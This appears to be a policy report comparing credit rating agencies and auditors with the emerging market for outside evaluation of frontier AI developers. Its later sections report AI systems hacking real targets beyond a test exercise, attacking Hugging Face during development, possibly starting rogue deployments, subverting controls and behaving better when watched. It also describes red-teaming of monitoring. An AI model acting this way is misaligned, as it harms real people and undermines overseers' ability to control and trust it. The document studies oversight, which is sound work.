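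Liability probably works in the opposite direction. Some smaller accounting firms avoid large clients because a single lawsuit could ruin them. AI evaluators whose contracts limit their liability face less of this risk, so even small ones can take on very large developers, but they also have less reason to be careful.

The number of clients matters most. In 2006, more than 1,500 American companies had revenues above $1 billion, and the law required each of them to have an audit. Each Big Four firm had over 1,000 public clients, so losing one seldom threatened the firm. Losing a client is a much greater threat to a frontier evaluator with only five possible clients. Its competitors also can't follow BDO's route to 24 FTSE 250 clients, because there are few mid-sized frontier developers with which a new evaluator could build a record.

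## What concentration did to credit ratings

Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the market for credit ratings. The borrowers they rate usually choose and pay them, and much of the work runs on software, so the industry resembles AI evaluation in ways that accounting doesn't. Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival was close to an experiment in whether competition keeps agencies from being captured by the borrowers who pay them. There is little sign that ratings became more accurate as Fitch grew, and all three agencies lost credibility in the financial crisis, when top-rated mortgage securities failed.

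### Grades and who pays for them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades run from AAA, the safest, down to C, and each step is called a notch. Grades of about BBB and above are called "investment grade". A city that sells $100 million of bonds will pay less interest if the bonds have a good grade.

Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. The US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* recounts that the business stagnated for decades after the crash of 1929, which the agencies had failed to predict. In 1970 the agencies switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the issuer of a bond hires the agency to rate it. Issuers were more dependable customers, because a subscriber can pass a rating on to people who haven't paid, while an issuer may be unable to sell its bonds without one. But the switch also replaced customers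 who had reason to want accurate ratings with customers who wanted high ones.

Government rules added to the demand for ratings. In 1936 a US bank regulator barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade, according to Carrier Management (2013). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings in its rules in 1975, and accepted only those from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. By the end of 2023, the SEC recognized ten agencies.

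The three original agencies still issue most ratings. The SEC (2025) gives these shares of all ratings outstanding at the end of 2023:

| Type of rating | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Seven other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 50% | 32% | 12% | 6% |
| Government bonds | 55% | 34% | 10% | 1% |
| Everything except government bonds | 33% | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Insurance companies | 32% | 12% | 15% | 41% |
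| Asset-backed securities | 20% | 27% | 20% | 33% |

The HHI is about 3,670 for all ratings, which is as concentrated as a market split equally among fewer than three firms. Without government bonds, which make up more than three-quarters of the total, it is about 2,300, the same as for American auditing in 2006. The three largest agencies earned 92% of the market's revenue in 2023.

Smaller agencies have done best by specializing. AM Best has more ratings of insurers than any other agency. KBRA, a newer firm, rated 63% by value of the commercial mortgage securities issued in 2023 without government backing, more than Moody's or S&P. The agencies' shares add up to well over 100% because such deals usually have more than one rating.

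### How shopping inflates honest ratings

A borrower that can choose its agency can ask several for a rating and use the most favorable one. This practice, called ratings shopping, can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

If a bond's true default risk is 2%, careful but imperfect agencies might each be equally likely to estimate it at 1%, 2% or 3%. If the borrower asks one agency, the published estimate will be right on average. If it asks two and publishes only the lower estimate, the published estimate will average about 1.56%, because the lower estimate is 1% in five of the nine equally likely pairs, 2% in three and 3% in one. With three agencies, the average falls to 1.33%.

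Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp formalized this argument in 2009 and added that complicated securities make the problem worse. If the bond were simple and the three possible estimates were 1.9%, 2% and 2.1%, shopping among three agencies would lower the average only to 1.93%. In a 2012 model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, agencies may also inflate ratings on purpose, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can then leave investors worse off than a monopoly would, because borrowers can't shop for ratings when there is only one agency.

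Investors who knew that a borrower had asked three agencies could correct the published estimate by adding about 0.67 percentage points, but they usually see only the ratings the borrower bought. A hospital would have the same problem if its chatbot vendor hired three auditors and showed it only one report. If three careful auditors each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous chatbot, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

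### What happened when Fitch grew

For decades Moody's and S&P dominated the corporate ratings market, and legislators and regulators repeatedly called for more competition. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) examined how the two firms' ratings changed as Fitch gained business. They measured competition by Fitch's market share, which grew at different speeds in different industries.

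Where Fitch had more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched bond yields less closely. A yield is the return investors demand for holding a bond, so it reflects their view of the risk. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. This is the most damaging of the three results because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer, but then the ratings should have predicted defaults as well as before.

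However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) repeated the test with controls for hidden differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings.

The evidence on how competition affects ratings of national governments is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated countries higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient to win business. The study also found that stricter regulation weakened the temptation to inflate ratings.

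It is still unclear whether competition from Fitch made corporate ratings worse, but none of these studies shows the clear improvement that legislators and regulators hoped for.

### Securities designed to pass a model

The closest precedent for automated AI testing comes from collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. To create one, a bank buys a pool of loans or bonds and divides the right to their income into layers called tranches. In a $1 billion CDO with a $700 million AAA tranche, the AAA investors lose money only after the other investors have lost $300 million.

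The bank wants the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept less interest on it. If AAA notes pay 5% and the next tranche pays 7%, moving $50 million up into the AAA tranche saves $1 million a year. An agency used a computer model to decide how large the tranche could be. The model simulated defaults in the pool many times, using assumptions about how often borrowers would default, how much would be recovered and, most importantly, how likely borrowers were to default together.

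The agencies let banks use their rating software for free. A bank could try different pools and tranches until it found a combination that produced the grade it needed, and it often knew the likely result before asking for a rating. Banks had a strong incentive to do this because many sales couldn't go ahead without particular grades.

A bank that can test a CDO's design in advance can use the test to improve it, for example by adding safer loans until it passes. Testing can do harm when the rating model measures a risk badly. In a hypothetical case, the model looks only at borrowers' average credit score. Borrowers who score 600 have a 12% chance of default, those who score 650 have a 5% chance, and those who score 700 have a 2% chance. A pool split evenly between 600s and 700s averages 650, so it gets the same grade as a pool of 650s, but 7% of its borrowers will default instead of 5%.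 If the 600s are cheap to buy, a bank with the software will soon find this out. AI developers can tune an AI model to a known benchmark in much the same way.

### Ratings more generous than the model

Banks didn't always need to game the agencies' models, because the agencies often gave higher ratings than those models supported. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used data from a leading agency on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

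In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation whose results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, so the agency's model was fairly standard. But the correlation between the model's AAA share and the actual AAA share was only 0.49. The agency had adjusted 84% of the CDOs upward, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA tranche.

The agency's adjustments to its model's results helped the weakest CDOs most. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, 42.6% of a deal could have been rated AAA under the model, but the agency allowed 69.4%. For the fifth that did best, the agency made almost no adjustment to the model's figure of 85.3%. As a result, quite different CDOs ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

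An experienced analyst can have good reasons to overrule a model, so Griffin and Tang looked for them. Neither the CDO manager's experience nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades by July 2009. If the adjustments had reflected real information missing from the model, those CDOs should have performed at least as well as the others.

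The agency also departed from its published default-rate standard for AAA securities. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs sold from January 1997 to March 2007 met it, and most of the rest met only the AA standard. From April 2007, most new CDOs matched the AAA standard exactly. If the agency had made no adjustments and had applied its published standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. Griffin and Tang estimate that the difference was worth about $94 million per CDO, or $86 billion in total.

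Large losses began in mid-2007, and mass downgrades of AAA tranches followed in 2008 and 2009. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch had written down more than $93 billion on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets.

S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts. The SEC had reviewed more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". There may have been so few because an analyst who knows that a bank can pay a small fee to cancel and go to a rival rarely needs an explicit order to feel pressure.

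*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found signs of this pressure. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one. If shopping were the whole problem, they should have been safer, because a bank would have had to find two lenient opinions. The two agencies disagreed considerably about how likely loans were to fail together, yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. Each also rated more generously than its own model supported when the other's assumptions were more lenient. Investors had paid extra for the second rating, although it was far from an independent check.

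The model was more accurate on these CDOs than the experts who overruled it, although the prediction about AI audits is that routine testing will be cheap and expert judgment will be worth paying for. The model wasn't good, since banks could design around it and it misjudged how many mortgages would fail at once, but its results were harder to influence than an analyst's judgment. An AI evaluator whose final conclusion is more favorable than its test results should therefore have to explain the difference publicly.

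### Buyers who want a high rating

Rules that rely on ratings create demand for them whether or not they are accurate, and can even make investors prefer inaccurate ones. US rules require insurers to hold more capital, a reserve against losses, for bonds with lower grades. If the rule were $1 per $100 of A-rated bonds and $4 per $100 of BB-rated bonds, an insurer with $1 billion of BB bonds could free $30 million by finding an agency that rated them A. This weakens the idea that investors discipline agencies, because the investor also benefits from the mistake, at least until the bonds default.

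Something like this may be happening in private credit, where investment funds and other lenders make loans that don't trade on public markets. Insurers that buy this debt often rely on private ratings, which only the borrower and selected investors can see. According to Institutional Investor, three Columbia Business School professors found that US life insurers' holdings of privately rated assets had grown from $46 billion to $481 billion. The professors think these ratings understate risk, by two to three notches according to The Royal Gazette.

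KBRA, which sells private ratings, disputes the study's methods in *Private Credit*. Independent research supports a milder version of the claim. Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, also estimate that privately rated bonds carry about three notches of additional risk, but they attribute a substantial part of it to the difficulty of selling the bonds rather than to hidden default risk. They found that the life insurers most affected by a proposed change in capital rules then drastically increased their use of private ratings, which fits the suspicion that insurers use them to hold less capital.

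*BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025) reports that smaller agencies' business grew quickly while the number of insurers' securities rated by the big three stayed roughly flat. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that smaller agencies may face commercial pressure to give favorable ratings.

SEC examiners saw some of that pressure in 2024. At one small agency, a senior employee involved in sales told an analyst that many ratings needed changing, and the agency hurriedly called a committee meeting to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings, but it sent the employee a warning letter. Examiners had earlier criticized another small agency for rewarding analysts' speed without regard to quality.

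A small agency can also struggle to satisfy rules meant to protect its independence. The SEC bars an agency from rating a client that supplies 10% or more of its revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) describes how Egan-Jones, one of the smaller recognized agencies, sought an exemption after a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings, but the SEC refused.

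Regulators have since tried to rely less on ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, required federal agencies to stop mandating the use of ratings in their rules, as the Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. Insurance is regulated mostly by the states, which still rely on ratings but with more checks. Since January 2026, the states' insurance commissioners have been able to override a private rating that is more than three notches from their own analysis, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*.

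Private rules also favor the big agencies. According to an opinion article in Open Banker, CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programs. This helps explain why the three agencies lost so little business after the crisis. They had 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023. Nearly all their clients stayed after a very public failure, partly because the alternatives were small and some investors weren't allowed to use them. The reputation model assumes instead that clients leave an auditor caught giving false reports.

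### The plan to assign agencies to issuers

The most direct way to prevent ratings shopping is to stop borrowers from choosing their agency. Section 939F of Dodd-Frank, which came from an amendment by Senator Al Franken, proposed having a public body or an industry self-regulator assign an agency to produce each initial rating for CDOs and other structured products. In the earlier example with three agencies, random assignment would raise the average published estimate from 1.33% to the true 2%. The borrower could still pay the fee, since this does much less harm when the borrower can't choose another agency.

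Congress required the SEC to study a system for assigning rating agencies, and then to set it up unless the SEC decided that an alternative would serve investors better, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*. The study, published in December 2012, laid out three options in the law firm Orrick's summary. The SEC could assign agencies, change how they are paid, or strengthen an existing program that gave agencies access to the data the hired agency used, to encourage them to publish ratings nobody had hired them to produce.

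The SEC staff recommended a discussion among supporters and critics but did not definitively recommend any of the three options, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in 2013 but did not adopt an assignment system afterward. The law had made delay easy by leaving the decision to the SEC's judgment, and the study gave critics three options to argue over instead of one.

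An assignment system would have had its own difficulties. An agency that is sure of getting work has less reason to do it well, so the public body would need to send more work to the better agencies. It could identify them by how well their ratings had predicted defaults, but a new kind of security might take years to produce enough defaults for a comparison. Investors might also assume that the government stood behind an assigned rating. And assignment wouldn't help if all the agencies made the same mistake about house prices. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund face several of the same problems.

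### Ratings that defaults can check

Defaults eventually show whether ratings were any good. If an agency puts the risk at 1% for each of 10,000 bonds, about 100 should default. If 300 do, investors have good reason to doubt the agency's judgment, even allowing for a recession. Bond yields provide a quicker check because they show every day how risky investors think the bonds are. Becker and Milbourn could measure the quality of ratings only because they had data on both defaults and yields.

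Frontier AI evaluators have far fewer outcomes to check their judgments against than credit rating agencies do. Suppose an evaluator reviews 20 models and judges that each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If it is right, there is an 82% chance that none of them will. If the true risk is 3% per model, that chance is still 54%. A clean record would hardly distinguish a good evaluator from a bad one, and there is no market price for a model's danger to compare the evaluator's estimates with.

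Events sometimes show quickly whether an AI evaluator was right. If an evaluator concludes that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, a user may prove it wrong within weeks. A hospital can count how many dangerous answers its chatbot gives in a year. But a judgment that a model would not sabotage its developer, or that its safeguards would stop a determined terrorist, may never be tested in practice. Good evaluations can also prevent the events that would have confirmed them. If an evaluator reports a serious flaw and the developer fixes it before release, outsiders may never learn whether the flaw would have caused harm.

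## Who evaluates the leading AI models, and on what terms

By early December 2026, six outside organizations had roles in the new evaluation programs at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only the nonprofit METR had a role at both. This only partly fits the third premise, that high-stakes work is concentrated in a few organizations. Several specialists share the testing of frontier models, but METR has by far the most visible role in judging a developer's overall risk.

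### Outside tests in system cards

When developers release a frontier model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organizations behind them. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and others ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

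These figures show how often developers cite outside evaluators, but not how much those evaluators contributed. The cards also omit information that developers and evaluators choose not to disclose, including some payments between them.

System cards can also omit assessments of a whole company, because those aren't tied to a model release. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down.

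None of the four companies had the right to approve the *Frontier Risk Report*, but each could redact its own confidential information or leave the project without public notice. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew.

### The main evaluators

The evaluators specialize in different risks. METR measures what AI agents can do without help, reviews developers' arguments about risk, and tries to defeat the software that monitors agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies behavior such as deception and builds open tools for analyzing what agents have done. Goodfire works on interpretability, trying to explain a model's behavior from its internal activity. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone create a biological weapon. Irregular, a security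 company, builds tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic used its tests in 2025.

Accenture, a large consulting company, entered this field by acquiring Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported in January that Accenture would take on Faculty's staff of about 400. That is a large team for AI evaluation, though many of them probably do other work. Faculty had already worked on AI safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026).

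Governments also test frontier models. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI published an account of the incident in August 2026, and both UK AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October.

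A government institute can still depend on developers for access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to UK AISI. On December 3, the British government answered that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). That answer does not mean the institute tests every such model.

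The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Its tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek needed less cooperation from the developer, because anyone can download those models.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside developers

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late and too narrow. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before the public sees it. The danger can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

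Apollo's main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by autonomous systems at OpenAI. The attack happened much earlier in development than outsiders normally test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But an evaluator that sees only the finished model cannot catch an attack that happens during development.

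In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei called on other developers to do the same and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

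Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to do the job. The comparison with bank supervisors is weak on authority, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But Anthropic would probably get bad publicity if it dismissed METR, and METR could still say what it had been unable to check.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. The White House accord was less demanding because it didn't require employee-level access.

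### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, on September 18. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty leads the work and will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends).

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Together that would average at least $400 million a year, a large sum for a young field. The money isn't a fee for a defined set of audits, and it is unclear how much of it will pay for testing Anthropic's own models. Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, nor a settled way to fund them.

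METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year when Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members used company equipment and worked in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

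Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators must have expertise in frontier models and be independent, which means they can't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to fit these conditions more easily than Accenture, which has been Anthropic's commercial partner since December 2025. Anthropic describes a jointly funded center inside Accenture for designing products that use Claude. Accenture is big enough that it may not depend on this business, but it has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than an evaluator that sells nothing with it.

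### OpenAI's arrangements

On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for choosing what to examine, settling disputes and publishing results. Each assessor gets the access that OpenAI thinks its task requires, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training).

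Apollo Research has the most clearly defined assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

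Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information supports a conclusion, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo faces an additional restriction on publishing what employees tell it. For example, an engineer might mention that a team turned off a monitor for a week. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings.

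METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR can set its priorities within the agreed access, and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organizations have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Earlier, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking that monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

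Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks, starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read transcripts of earlier tests and training. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused.

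Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users and a released one didn't, the public would learn only about the released model. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is supposed to oversee the company independently, would receive the unredacted findings, but outsiders couldn't check how the committee responded.

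Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as an independent check on the company.

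### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Researchers quickly complained that these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow assignments and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might discover problems that nobody had thought to mention.

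OpenAI also keeps a list of employees whom Apollo's staff can speak to. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have something uncomfortable to report from approaching Apollo.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but an assessor can have deep access to one subject and still have far less access to the company than an employee does.

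The best evidence comes from Transluce, which said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's and had little to gain by playing down an agreement it had just signed. Even Mowshowitz, who is pleased with OpenAI's choice of assessors, concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge, though it plausibly meets the weaker commitment in the White House accord. OpenAI could still keep the pledge later. It and Transluce have stated a shared intention to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

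METR's access at Anthropic had limits too. For an assessment that ran from August 12 to October 29, METR saw internal measurements and interviewed researchers, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models. METR still got more access than it had expected.

### What METR's reviews added to the test results

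METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available record of what an outside expert can contribute beyond running tests. In a risk report, a developer argues that its models pose acceptably low risk. METR began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. By March 2026, METR was combining confidential evidence from Anthropic with its own measurements of the length of tasks a model could complete.

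In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had supported it. Part of the argument rested on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but its own tests and the lack of public signs of automation persuaded it otherwise. Running tests on the model would not have caught the mistake in the survey.

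METR's October review shows what evidence from inside a company can change. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supported this claim by arguing that the company's models were probably not very good at doing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm a misaligned model attempted.

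METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A developer can't rely on limited abilities for long. If the next model can do harm without being noticed, the same reassuring scores on alignment tests would justify much less confidence.

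Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. But the review was fairly lightweight, since they relied only on what Anthropic had written and didn't inspect its systems. Anthropic could also have blocked or redacted the review, although it did neither.

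METR had much more to work with in its next project, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They also said they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The main statistical estimate was 1.9, but it depended on judgments that software couldn't settle. Different assumptions about how hard the test tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the training run.

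METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and a caveat that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's numbers that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

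Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While gathering material for METR in August, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

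### Findings that readers can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could report this because it had negotiated the right to disclose when redactions affected its findings. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers move faster.

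A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head for Britain and Ireland, White (2026), refused to provide the omitted evidence. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that withholding the evidence made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, accepting that Anthropic might have commercial reasons not to publish the material but asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

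METR's evaluation is close to a pure credence good. Parliament can see where the gaps are, but without the evidence it has to rely largely on METR's reputation. A confidential copy of the evidence would help the committee more than another summary, and would let it check whether that reputation was deserved.

### How much the evaluators overlap

The table shows publicly described work by the six organizations in the two embedded programs. A blank doesn't mean an evaluator has never worked for that developer. Apollo, for example, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic in 2025.

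| Evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Embedded team, report reviews, model tests | Embedded pilot, model tests | Early 2026 risk assessment | Early 2026 risk assessment |
| Accenture's Faculty | Embedded evaluation | Earlier safety work | | |
| Apollo Research | | Embedded pilot | | |
| Goodfire | | Embedded pilot | | |
| SecureBio | Outside evaluator | | | |
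| Transluce | | Embedded pilot | | |

METR appears in four of the ten filled cells, Faculty in two, and the others in one each. METR has two of the seven roles in the current programs at Anthropic and OpenAI. If each role counts equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for those seven roles is about 1,840, equivalent to between five and six equal-sized evaluators. That is less concentrated than American financial auditing, but with so few roles, one addition can change the index considerably. If Hugging Face joined Anthropic's program, it would fall to about 1,560.

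Counting roles also treats a six-week pilot as equal to a partnership worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Accenture's planned $1 billion averages $200 million a year, while METR says it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Accenture could soon dominate the field financially, but so far it is METR's conclusions that have led a parliamentary committee to demand the evidence.

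There is less overlap in what the evaluators examine. At OpenAI, Apollo and METR will both study whether training produces misaligned models, so one might notice something the other missed. Transluce will examine tests for some of the same behavior. OpenAI has not given any of the four a first-phase assignment on biological weapons. At Anthropic, SecureBio covers biological weapons, while METR and Faculty both work on alignment.

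### Whether the leading names are becoming fixed

Past relationships clearly helped some evaluators gain access. Before they became embedded evaluators, METR had reviewed Anthropic's reports, Faculty had worked with Anthropic, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. Amodei's pledge mentioned METR as an example before Anthropic had published its conditions for choosing evaluators. Newcomers can't show that they would keep a developer's secrets until a developer shares some with them.

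The programs are also very new. OpenAI calls its programs pilots, and Apollo and Transluce had not yet published their reports as of early December. Anthropic was talking to more organizations, and Transluce planned to embed staff at other developers. Transluce also agreed to describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare evaluators' access directly and rely less on their reputations.

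No evaluator's lead is secure, because the methods are still unsettled. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing", because developers don't yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it. A newcomer with a better test could still compete, though readers rely on familiar names in the meantime.

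Acquisitions could reduce the number of outside evaluators even as funding increases. Faculty is now part of Accenture, and if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it would have turned an outside evaluator into an internal department. Developers and evaluators compete for the same researchers, so more acquisitions could follow.

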